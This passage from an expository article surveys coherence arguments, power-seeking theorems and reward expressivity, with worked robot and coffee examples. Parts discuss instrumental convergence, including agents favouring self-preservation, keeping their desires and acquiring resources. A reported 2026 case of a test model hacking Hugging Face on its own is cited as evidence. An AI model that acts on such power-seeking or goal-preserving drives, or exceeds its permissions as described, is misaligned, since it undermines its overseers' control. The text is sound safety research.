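Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post and accepted its central claim, but doubted that Shah had identified what Yudkowsky meant. Kosoy thought the coherence arguments were meant to show that expected utility maximisation is the right model for an agent already assumed to be goal-directed, not to derive goals from intelligence. Kosoy conceded that this conclusion achieves little without further constraints on the utility function, and took this as a sign that the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting is poorly suited to studying goal-directed behaviour.

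The two disagreed more about the need for goals. Kosoy argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would require elaborate long-term plans, and that the ability to produce them is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah replied that Google Maps plans without pursuing instrumental subgoals. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, whereas a general intelligence builds its own, and any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world includes the fact that resources are useful. Kosoy also thought it wouldn't help much to have a human carry out the plans, since a person who blindly follows a plan they cannot understand is just an extension of the machine. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, and more likely than he had believed in 2018. But he based this on how developers train systems, and denied that the theorem gave any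 further reason to expect it.

#### Pressure towards coherence

Grace objected that Shah's argument concerns logical implication, when what matters is probability. Every behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but this shows only that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero. Coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Grace argued that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and the preferences that produce its actions. An observer can always invent preferences that fit the behaviour, but the agent may have different ones. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the first offer included.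 An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

Grace identified three ways such a reason could take effect: the agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent competitors may displace it. She expected reform to leave an agent close to where it began. Someone who wavers between giving ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on twelve, and very unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. The reformed agent wastes less, so it is better at getting what it already wanted. Few starting points would lead to Shah's twitching robot. Grace did not know how strong the pressure is, and noted that well-known inconsistencies remain in human choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

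Shah replied under Grace's essay that the argument works if one assumes that the agent cares about something and that what it cares about is probably simple, but he thought this assumption already amounts to goal-directedness. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She proposed that coherence pushes agents from the first towards the second. Shah accepted this as basically right but doubted an earlier step, the inference from intelligence to having goals even weakly. He questioned whether it was accurate to describe GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, as caring about anything.

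AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page that Grace wrote after the exchange, describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence for systems with some minimal degree of goal-directedness. Shah approved the summary. The title of his own post, which originally used "imply", also changed. Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" because in ordinary speech "imply" often means only "make more probable".

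Richard Ngo thought that Grace had left the main gap open. Her argument depends on an agent having internal preferences distinct from its behaviour, but when she came close to defining them, she described a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is itself behaviour. He compared utility to health points in computer games. One could prove that more points are always better in a certain class of games, and people do die when they take too much damage, but nobody knows what it means for a human to have a certain number of health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, but said that the same number would not help someone design an artificial liver. Similarly, utility functions may help an outsider predict an agent's choices without explaining how a mind produces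 them.

#### Goals that shorten the description

Another approach accepts that every policy has a utility function and asks whether the function makes the policy easier to describe. "Win at chess", together with a search procedure, takes far less space than a list of the moves a strong program would make in every position. Shah's function saves no space, because defining it requires writing down the whole policy. The length of the utility function has to be compared with the length of the policy. The agent that always takes option A has a very short utility function, but its policy is also very short, so describing it in terms of goals adds nothing. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) develops a measure of this kind, which compares the explanation that a behaviour comes from a device that turns inputs into outputs with the explanation that it comes from an agent with a goal.

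Ronny Fernandez answered Shah with a proposal for what "goal-directed" should mean, and Shah replied that he had already considered that reading and argued against it. An observer could use a satisfactory measure of goal-directedness to identify which systems have goals, but this would not answer Shah's original challenge to show that a superintelligent system must have them. The co-author who had corrected Shah's construction tried to close this gap by arguing from physics that an arbitrary policy over long histories amounts to a look-up table larger than the universe, so anything people can build must be more regular. But a random number generator connected to motors is easy to build, and it has no goal. The participants left open whether someone could rework the coherence theorems to include an assumption of simplicity.

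### The exchange of 2026

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky posted a new comment under Shah's post, arguing that the objection missed the original argument entirely. If an AI system in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes pays a penny for each of three trades that bring it back to its starting point, training will score that strategy down, just as natural selection has done with organisms. A preference for histories that contain circular trades is possible in theory, but training would "crush out" such preferences. As evidence, he cited an event from July 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that a system full of arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent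 to do that.

One commenter divided the argument in two. The first part, which needs a separate justification, is that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will pursue dangerous instrumental goals. The commenter took Shah's point to be only that the second part is not enough. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's remark about training was a good way to justify the first part, and expected future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that they will, and the commenter considered that gap important for anyone trying to make AI safe.

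Much of the rest of the discussion was about the phrase "coherence arguments". One participant used it for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's appeal to training, and therefore called Shah's title false. The commenter who had divided the argument in two wanted to reserve the phrase for the claim that agents who steer effectively towards outcomes behave like utility maximisers. How developers will train their systems is a different kind of prediction. The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a school where the pupils do not care about ending up with money and only want to make prices show their favourite numbers. There would be easy profits everywhere, and nobody would take them. The reply was that these pupils would soon run out of money and traders with coherent strategies would dominate the market. That happens only if some trader wants the money, which is the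 premise in dispute.

In *Foom and Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls an agent that cares only about future outcomes a "pure consequentialist". He traces several of Yudkowsky's other views to the expectation that superintelligent systems will be pure consequentialists by default. A commenter on the piece objected that Yudkowsky had never committed to so strong a claim, and might accept a mixture of preferences about outcomes and about other things.

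Training is a better reason than the theorem to expect preferences over outcomes, but how strong a reason depends on what the trainers grade. Training that scores only whether a parcel arrives will eliminate circular routes. If the clinic also penalises the robot for entering patients' rooms on the way, it rewards some histories more than others that end in the same state. Training also does nothing to remove an odd preference that never lowered the system's score during training.

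### Counting goals by relabelling outcomes

Alexander Turner and his co-authors use a restriction on outcomes to prove theorems about probabilities. The theorems do not show that every utility maximiser seeks power, and Shah's robot is a counterexample to that claim. In the first version, they drew a reward for each state independently from the same distribution and showed that a sufficiently patient optimal agent tends to steer towards parts of the environment that give it access to more final states. The later version counts permutations of a utility function's values and needs no distribution.

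The symmetry condition is that one side of a choice must contain a relabelled copy of the other. In the robot's choice, the storeroom is now on the left and the two offices are on the right. Swapping the labels "storeroom" and "first office" turns any ranking with the storeroom on top into one with the first office on top. Swapping "storeroom" and "second office" puts the second office on top. Each ranking that sends the robot left therefore yields two that send it right, and no ranking appears twice, because the two swaps put different offices first. So at least two thirds of the rankings favour going right. In general, if the larger side contains n separate copies of the smaller, it holds the best option in at least n/(n + 1) of the relabellings, ties aside.

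The condition fails if the robot can reach the offices only by a lift that jams one time in four, because swapping the labels of outcomes cannot turn the certainty of the storeroom into a gamble. With four outcomes (the storeroom, two offices and a jam) and utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the lift is the better choice in 16 of the 24 possible assignments. With utilities of 0, 8, 9 and 10, it is better in only 12, which is no longer a majority. The options are the same in both cases, but an agent that finds three of the four outcomes almost equally good has more to lose by taking the lift.

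#### The same proportions for preference orderings

Turner then proved that the result carries over exactly from utility functions to preference orderings that obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Let φ be a relabelling of the outcomes, and for any lottery L let φ(L) be the lottery that gives to φ(o) the probability that L gave to o. Define a relabelled preference by

L ≺_φ M exactly when φ(L) ≺ φ(M),

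where ≺ means "is worse than".

1. Suppose the utility function u represents the original ordering. Then φ(L) ≺ φ(M) exactly when φ(L) has a lower expected value of u than φ(M).
2. The expected value of u under φ(L) is the same as the expected value, under L itself, of the function that assigns u(φ(o)) to each outcome o. Both calculations multiply the same probabilities by the same numbers.
3. So the relabelled ordering also obeys the axioms, and the relabelled utility function represents it.

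Each relabelled ordering corresponds to exactly one relabelled utility function. Two utility functions represent the same ordering only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Relabelling doesn't change the average or the spread of the numbers, so the only such transformation that can connect two relabelled functions is the identity. Proportions are therefore the same for orderings as for utility functions. If going right is better under two thirds of the utility functions, it is also better under two thirds of the orderings.

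Turner concludes that, where the theorems apply, an agent's obedience to the axioms is evidence about how it will behave. Suppose someone would otherwise give even odds on whether the robot goes left or right. If they learn that it has coherent preferences over the three end states, but not what those preferences are, they should raise the probability that it goes right to two thirds. This conclusion agrees with Grace about probability, and it depends on the restriction that Shah wanted someone to justify.

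#### Why the majority disappears for histories

Turner shows that for utilities over action-observation histories, which record everything the agent does and observes, coherence gives no information about what behaviour to expect. The robot's two idle turns in the storeroom are a small example of this, since they cut the share of goals that favour going right from two thirds to one half.

In general, this is because histories that differ only in an action with no effect still count as different. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent chooses among k actions at each of T steps. Every first action is followed by k^(T−1) possible histories, whether it leaves the agent free to move around or locked in a cupboard. The tree of histories after one first action is a relabelled copy of the tree after any other, so each first action leads to the best history in exactly 1/k of the relabellings.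 Shah's construction belongs to this setting, where a goal such as "turn left at step 40 if the lift was out of order at step 12" has the same weight as delivering parcels.

The number of final states also depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. If the modeller distinguishes ten places in the storeroom where the robot could park, there are ten final states on the left and two on the right, so going left is best in five sixths of the rankings. The theorem is correct for every such description, but its prediction about a real agent depends on which differences that agent could care about, and the axioms do not specify them.

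Turner acknowledged the possible objection that designers do not draw reward functions from such a distribution, but thought we could still learn a good deal from the results about the pressures that optimisation creates. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had earlier proved, without counting goals, that an optimal agent will use up the resources in a region it does not care about if those resources let it achieve strictly higher utility elsewhere. Neither assumption holds for every goal. Extra resources do not increase the twitching robot's utility, and an agent that cares about the people in a region is not indifferent to that region.

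Turner hopes for a theorem that derives resources from the structure of the world. In a strategy game, units and buildings are created and destroyed, and the distant future depends mainly on a few totals, such as the amount of gold. Agents that want to control anything far away will compete for the same few quantities. This would limit the count to goals about distant things, so a preference for turning left in the storeroom would no longer weigh as much as a preference for an office.

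### Random desires in Gallow and Tarsney

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested a stronger claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain means, among them preserving themselves and their goals, improving themselves and acquiring resources. He took this as a reason to expect that creating superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent with random desires and asked which choices instrumental rationality would make more likely. He found that the agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its desires and options that give it more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means Bostrom listed.

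A small calculation explains the first bias. An agent chooses between one certain outcome and two even gambles, each over its own pair of outcomes, and the utility of every outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The certain outcome is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, and a gamble is less likely to have one because its expected utility is the average of two utilities. The calculation also applies if the outcomes are whole histories. The exact cancellation for histories therefore depends on a deterministic environment, and chance can bring back a slight bias, but towards certainty rather than resources.

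The bias towards preserving desires is larger. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and later choose the better of two outcomes, or accept new random desires and later choose between two other outcomes. By its present standards, a choice made under the new desires is no better than a coin toss. With the same normal distribution, keeping its desires is better about 70% of the time.

Gallow's third bias is close to Turner's theorem, and both depend on what counts as a choice, since even an agent in a locked room chooses which way to face. Gallow concedes to Bostrom that rationality alone makes some instrumental choices more likely, even for an agent with random desires, but he concludes that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

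Christian Tarsney concedes more in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (June 2025). He formalises power and instrumental convergence in decision theory and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing about its goals. For example, a robot in a clinic might be able to obtain either the key to the pharmacy or the password to the payroll. Each would let it do things the other would not, and which is more useful depends on its goals.

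The problem shrinks when one option includes almost everything the others offer. An agent with every key and password in a building could do whatever the holder of any one of them could do, so we could tell that its position was more powerful without knowing its goals. For this reason, Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

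## From a utility over whole histories to a reward at each step

A utility function over histories assigns a single number to everything that happens from beginning to end, while most reinforcement learning algorithms use a numerical reward at each step. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong asked whether the two are equivalent, because AI safety groups mostly worked with utility functions and machine learning mostly used rewards. According to the four theorems in his blog post *Utility versus Reward function*, they are equivalent if the agent knows how many steps it will take, but only partly equivalent if the interaction may go on forever.

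Rewards are easy to turn into a utility function, since the utility of a history can be the discounted sum of its rewards. At any point the agent cannot change the part of that sum it has already received, so a policy that maximises the expected sum also maximises the expected value of the rest. If the rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, the sum is finite even for an endless history.

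### When the agent knows the number of steps

For the opposite direction, Armstrong lets the reward depend on the whole history so far and picks any policy as a reference. Let V(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows the reference policy from history h onwards. The reward for extending a history hₙ₋₁ by one step to hₙ is the change in expected utility:

R(hₙ) = V(hₙ) − V(hₙ₋₁)

If the interaction ends after m steps, the rewards after step n add up to V(hₘ) − V(hₙ), because the values in between cancel. The agent has no decisions left at hₘ, so V(hₘ) is the utility of the complete history, whatever the reference policy. V(hₙ) is fixed once the agent reaches hₙ, so maximising the remaining reward is the same as maximising utility.

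Ines's utilities for the delivery robot are 3 for delivery, 1 for an idle robot and −1 for a jam. If the reference policy is to take the lift, the expected utility at the dock is 2. Reaching the landing by either route makes delivery certain and raises the expected utility to 3, so the reward is 1. A jam lowers it to −1, for a reward of −3, and staying at the dock lowers it to 1, for a reward of −1. The expected total reward is 1 for the stairs, 0 for the lift and −1 for staying, each 2 less than that option's expected utility (3, 2 and 1). If the reference policy were to take the stairs, the totals would be 0, −1 and −2.

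Armstrong cautions that the equivalence holds only for agents that calculate expected values perfectly. If the utility depends only on the history, though, the equivalence holds even when the estimates are wrong, as long as they are fixed. A mistaken jam rate changes V at the dock, but this shifts the total reward of every history by the same amount. The caution matters when the utility depends on something the robot never observes, such as whether the medicine in the parcel has spoiled, because then even the last value of V is an estimate.

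### When the interaction has no last step

Without a last step, V may never reach the actual utility. Armstrong adapts the construction by dividing the nth change in expected utility by the discount γⁿ, which cancels the discounting. He proves that this works if events after step n matter less and less as n grows.

Otherwise, the rewards can fail to distinguish between policies with different utilities. In his counterexample, the utility is 1 if the robot takes the stairs every day forever and 0 if it ever takes the lift, and the reference policy is to take the lift every day. Then V is 0 after every history, so every policy gets a reward of 0 at every step, although taking the stairs forever has a utility of 1.

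This counterexample fails under a different reference policy. If that policy is to take the stairs every day, V is 1 until the first lift ride and 0 afterwards. The discounted return is then 0 for taking the stairs forever and −1 for any history with a lift ride, which equals the utility minus 1. However, the penalty for a first lift ride on day n must be 1/γⁿ before discounting. With γ = ½, it is 1,024 on day 10 and more than a million on day 20.

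The rewards can grow this way even when each step matters less than the one before. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent gains 1/n² in utility for choosing a certain action at step n. The total utility stays below 1.65, but with γ = ½ the reward at step n has to be 2ⁿ/n², which is about 10 at step 10 and 2,600 at step 20. For any discount factor below 1, the rewards eventually grow without limit.

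Practical algorithms usually assume bounded rewards, which restrict the goals that can be expressed much further. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, events from step n onwards can change the discounted return by at most 2Mγⁿ/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same return. The return is therefore a continuous function of the history.

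The goal "take the stairs infinitely often" has no such property. After any finite history, the robot can take the stairs forever, for a utility of 1, or the lift forever, for a utility of 0, so no bounded discounted reward can reproduce these utilities.

Neither a better reference policy nor unbounded rewards would let discounted rewards express this goal. Suppose the running total of discounted rewards settled at 1 for every history with infinitely many stairs days and at 0 for every other history. A robot could then take the lift until the total fell below ⅓, which must happen because taking the lift forever has a utility of 0. It could then take the stairs until the total exceeded ⅔, and keep alternating this way. This robot would take the stairs infinitely often, so its total should settle at 1, but the total would keep moving between below ⅓ and above ⅔.

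If the agent gets a reward of 1 each day it takes the stairs, the best policy is to take them every day, and that policy achieves the goal. But taking the stairs every second day is worse under this reward, although both policies have the same utility, so the translation preserves one best policy but not the ranking of policies.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to want continuity anyway. They generalise AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward across all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones, so that it can pursue utility functions over histories. An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, but may not exist otherwise. In their example, the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at time step t, and 0 if it never does. Acting one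 step later always gives more utility, so no policy is optimal.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Armstrong's rewards can depend on the whole history so far, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) to find exactly which goals fit this description. They define a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories.

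If rewards may depend on the history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. They yield a utility u for every finite history, and the reward for a step t after a history h can be

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h followed by t. Unfinished histories have their own utilities here, so the construction needs no reference policy. But calculating the reward may require a complete memory. Suppose the robot has to make its evening round in exactly the order of its morning round. To reward the evening's steps correctly, someone has to remember the whole morning.

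A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of each of its histories. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise.

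In terms of utilities, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Placing the step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t), whatever the histories are. If γ(t) is 1 and A and B are equally likely, the agent does not care which of them begins with t.

By the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that expected utility ranks the lotteries, the empty history has a utility of 0, and

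u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The main step of the proof is to let B be the empty history. The fifth axiom then becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and u(t) serves as the reward r(t). The rewards are unique up to a positive factor. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

#### At least one coffee and exactly one coffee

A night nurse at the clinic wants at least one coffee. Each step either brings a coffee (c) or does not (n), and the utility of a history is 1 if it contains a coffee and 0 otherwise. Placing c in front of any history makes its utility 1, so the reward r(c) is 1 and the discount factor γ(c) is 0. Placing n in front leaves the utility unchanged, so r(n) = 0 and γ(n) = 1. The goal satisfies the fifth axiom, and because γ(c) = 0, steps after the first coffee don't affect the utility.

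Another nurse wants exactly one coffee. A single coffee has a utility of 1, so r(c) = 1. Two coffees have a utility of 0, so 0 = 1 + γ(c) × 1, which would make γ(c) equal to −1. The theorem does not allow negative discount factors, and one would not help anyway, because the formula would then give three coffees a utility of 1 + γ(c) × 0 = 1 when it should be 0. A coffee is better than no coffee at first but worse once the nurse has had one, and no Markov reward can express this reversal. A reward that depends on the history can be 1 for the first coffee, −1 for the second and 0 for any others. The only memory this requires is a counter with three values, "none", "one" and "more".

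Even a preference for "at least one coffee" needs two discount factors. γ must be 1 until the first coffee arrives, so that waiting doesn't make the coffee worth less, and 0 from then on, so that a second coffee adds nothing. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount factor cannot capture all the preferences we might consider rational, and that the factor should depend on the state and the action. A designer can get the same effect with a constant factor of 1 by ending the episode when the first coffee arrives.

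The theorem concerns finite histories, so Bowling and colleagues need an assumption to apply it to policies. They count one policy as at least as good as another if the first policy's lottery over histories is at least as good at every length beyond some point. Abel and Ho call this a natural view but only one choice among several. The theorem does not cover goals such as "take the stairs infinitely often", which distinguish only between endless histories.

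### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task by the desired behaviour, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward expresses in a given environment.

One of their examples is "always go in the same direction". Suppose the robot patrols a floor divided into squares, may start in any of them, and knows only which square it is in. There are four acceptable policies: always north, always east, always south and always west. If a reward function makes all four optimal, then each of the four moves is optimal in every square. A policy that goes north from one square and east from the next is then optimal too, so no reward function makes only the four acceptable policies optimal.

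Giving the four policies unequal values does not help. Changing the move in any one square turns "always east" into an unacceptable policy, which must have a lower value. In a problem of this kind, a policy is optimal if no change in a single state improves it, so "always east" is optimal. The same argument applies to the other three directions, so the zigzag is again optimal.

The failure disappears if the state also records the robot's last direction, because the reward function can then reward repeating it. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to the fifth axiom, since whether a move is good depends on the moves before it. They treat another of the 2021 examples differently, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, so under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions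 nobody can prefer one to the other.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the environments were tiny and the tasks arbitrary, the experiment does not establish how often the tasks people care about lack a suitable reward. For a given finite environment, an algorithm can either construct a suitable reward function or report that none exists, in polynomial time. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

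#### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires a reward function to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. It proves that, under this requirement, a single Markov reward can combine several reward functions only by a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out maximising the lowest-scoring objective, giving one objective strict priority over another, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

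They also prove that a Markov reward cannot make an agent more risk-averse about the rewards it already has. Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose the clinic values parcels by the square root of the number delivered. The first parcel then adds 1, the second about 0.41 and the third about 0.32, but a Markov reward has to be the same for each unless the state reveals how many have arrived. In general, if two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least ½ rank all sequences of states and actions alike, the return under one is a positive affine transformation of the return under the other. None of the standard risk-averse utility functions is such a transformation.

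This theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible past. In these environments, the state determines how much reward the agent has received, so a Markov reward can express any attitude to risk. But the designer has to know the environment in detail to design such a reward, and the same reward function would produce different behaviour in other environments.

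A third class of tasks, such as "always be able to return to the dock", depends on what the agent could do. In any one building, a designer can list the rooms from which the robot has a way back and penalise it for entering the others, but a new one-way door can make that list wrong. Every task of this kind has a suitable reward function in each environment, but no single reward function is suitable in all environments unless the task's dependence on the environment is trivial.

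### How other ways of stating goals compare

Markov rewards are not unusual in having gaps. Subramani and colleagues compared every pair among their 17 ways of stating goals. Some of the gaps they found look like this in the case of coffee:

| Way of stating a goal | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Coffee at some point, no matter when |
| Long-run average reward | Coffee on the first day, among policies that behave alike later |
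| A logical formula that is true or false of each history | Three coffees above two, and two above one |
| Any utility function over histories | At least an even chance of coffee, with no credit for a higher chance |
| Any function that gives each policy a number | Safety first, with coffee only to break ties |

The first gap also results from continuity. Suppose the robot fetches a coffee with probability p every minute. For any p above 0 a coffee is certain to arrive eventually, but for p = 0 it never does, so the chance of success jumps from 1 to 0. The expected return from a discounted Markov reward cannot jump like this as p falls to 0. This does not contradict the Markov Reward Theorem, because there the discount factor stays at 1 until the coffee arrives and policies are compared over finite histories.

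The fourth gap is that even a utility function over whole histories can't express some goals. If histories with coffee have higher utility than histories without it, a 90% chance of coffee has higher expected utility than a 50% chance. Suppose instead that a 50% chance fully meets the goal and a higher chance is no better. This goal violates the independence axiom because it depends on the probability of coffee as well as on whether there is coffee.

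Some of the 17 ways of specifying an objective can express everything that some others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive are too difficult to optimise in general. Their comparison covers only constant discount factors and policies that depend only on the current state, so some of the results may differ for agents with memory.

### Whether reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They also said that one number per step can express a weighted mix of several goals, a preference about when benefits arrive, and a liking or dislike of risk. The claim about weighted goals agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem. The claim about risk depends on what information the reward can use. A risk-averse agent can maximise a utility function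 over histories, and some history-based reward expresses that function. But this does not guarantee that a designer can express the same risk aversion in a reward for an algorithm that takes only the current state as input.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted sums overlook some good compromises. Suppose one route through the clinic scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third route's weighted sum is always 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so a weighted sum never favours the third. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of 5 on both counts, which beats the third route if only averages matter. But the third route is better for someone who wants every trip to be tolerable on both counts.

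Silver and his co-authors had argued that maximizing a single reward is the general problem, and that solving it would also solve special cases such as problems with several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself a special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They are right about the formalism. But the theorems imply that, if the reward may depend on the history, Silver and his co-authors have a good answer in many cases, which is to add memory to the state.

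#### Adding the past to the state

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this answer for goals that depend on the total reward. They add to the state a number called the stock, an idea that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had introduced in 2011 for a measure of risk. After each reward r the stock changes from c to

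(c + r)/γ.

With γ = 1, the stock is a starting value plus all the rewards so far. Suppose each coffee brings a reward of 1 and the stock starts at −1. The stock reaches 0 after one coffee and 1 after two, so an agent that wants it to finish at 0 can serve exactly one coffee by looking only at the current state and the stock. When γ is below 1, dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

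The same device handles several kinds of caution about risk, some constraints, and goals of keeping a quantity near a target. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested it in small grid environments and in the video game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach various scores specified by the stock. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which combines the stock with general discounting, notes that the formula excludes a discount factor of 0. The goal "at least one coffee" needs that factor in the Markov Reward Theorem, although an agent with a stock could pursue the goal in another way.

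Bowling and colleagues make a similar defence for rewards that come from a designer, who may observe and remember more than the agent. If the fifth axiom holds for the designer's richer histories, there is a Markov reward over what the designer observes. The agent may still need the same memory to act well. If the designer counts the coffees but the robot does not, the robot receives 1 for some coffees and −1 for others and cannot tell which is coming.

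#### Goals that memory does not rescue

Memory cannot help with a goal that violates the other four axioms. Suppose the clinic wants as many deliveries as possible but accepts at most one jam every eight days on average. Using the lift delivers four parcels a day on average but causes a jam one day in four, while using the stairs delivers three and causes no jams. The clinic prefers the stairs because the lift exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows its plan or has the day off. The lift plan then causes one jam every eight days on average, which is within the limit, and delivers 2 parcels a day compared with 1.5 for the stairs, so the clinic prefers the lift. Independence forbids this reversal because both plans were mixed with the same day off.

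Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can also violate continuity. They conclude that, under their assumptions, the reward hypothesis holds if and only if the five axioms do, but they do not claim that every sensible goal satisfies the axioms. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the goals that violate the axioms are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues recommend that designers learn what the axioms exclude before writing a reward function and remain open to other ways of describing goals.

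For goals that do satisfy the first four axioms, including the whole history in the state always makes a Markov reward possible, but it also makes computation much harder. Abel and Ho observe that Markov rewards have appealed to people less for what they can express than for the efficient computation that the Bellman equations allow. Adding a coffee counter with three values to the state hardly slows this computation. But if four different things can happen at each step, a record of ten steps has more than a million possible values, and each further step multiplies that number by four.

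## Adding a constant to every reward

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows a constant to be added to a utility function, but the Markov Reward Theorem only allows rewards to be multiplied by a positive factor. Adding b to every utility raises the expected utility of every lottery by b, because probabilities sum to 1, so the ranking stays the same. Adding c to every reward adds c once per step, so the total change depends on the length of the history. This makes no difference if all histories have the same length or none ever ends. But if the agent can influence how long the interaction lasts, the constant gives it a reason to continue if c is positive or to stop if c is negative.

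### Ten steps with an exit

At each of up to ten steps, the clinic's robot can wait, which earns a reward of 0, or exit by handing over its last parcel, which earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the robot is indifferent about when it exits. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should exit at once, because a reward of 2 at step ten contributes only 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.8.

If we add 1 to each reward the robot receives, exiting at once gives 3. Exiting at step ten gives nine rewards of 1 and one of 3, which total 12 without discounting and about 7.3 with γ = 0.9. The best policy is now to delay the exit as long as possible. At this discount factor, any constant above 2/9 has the same effect.

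| Rewards (return with γ = 0.9 in brackets) | Exit at once | Exit at step ten | Never exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (2) | 2 (0.8) | 0 (0) |
| 1 added to each reward received | 3 (3) | 12 (7.3) | 10 (6.5) |
| 1 added at all ten steps, even after the exit | 12 (8.5) | 12 (7.3) | 10 (6.5) |

In the last row, the robot keeps collecting the constant after it leaves. Every policy then gains the same amount, 10 or about 6.5, and the original ranking returns.

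Textbooks often treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 0 at every step. This convention doesn't change any return, but it fixes the value of being finished at 0. Adding 1 only to the rewards before the episode ends therefore makes waiting more valuable relative to being finished.

The two versions of Shah's construction differ by a constant added to every reward, which is why only the version with scores of 1 gave the robot a reason to prolong its work.

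### The condition on terminal states

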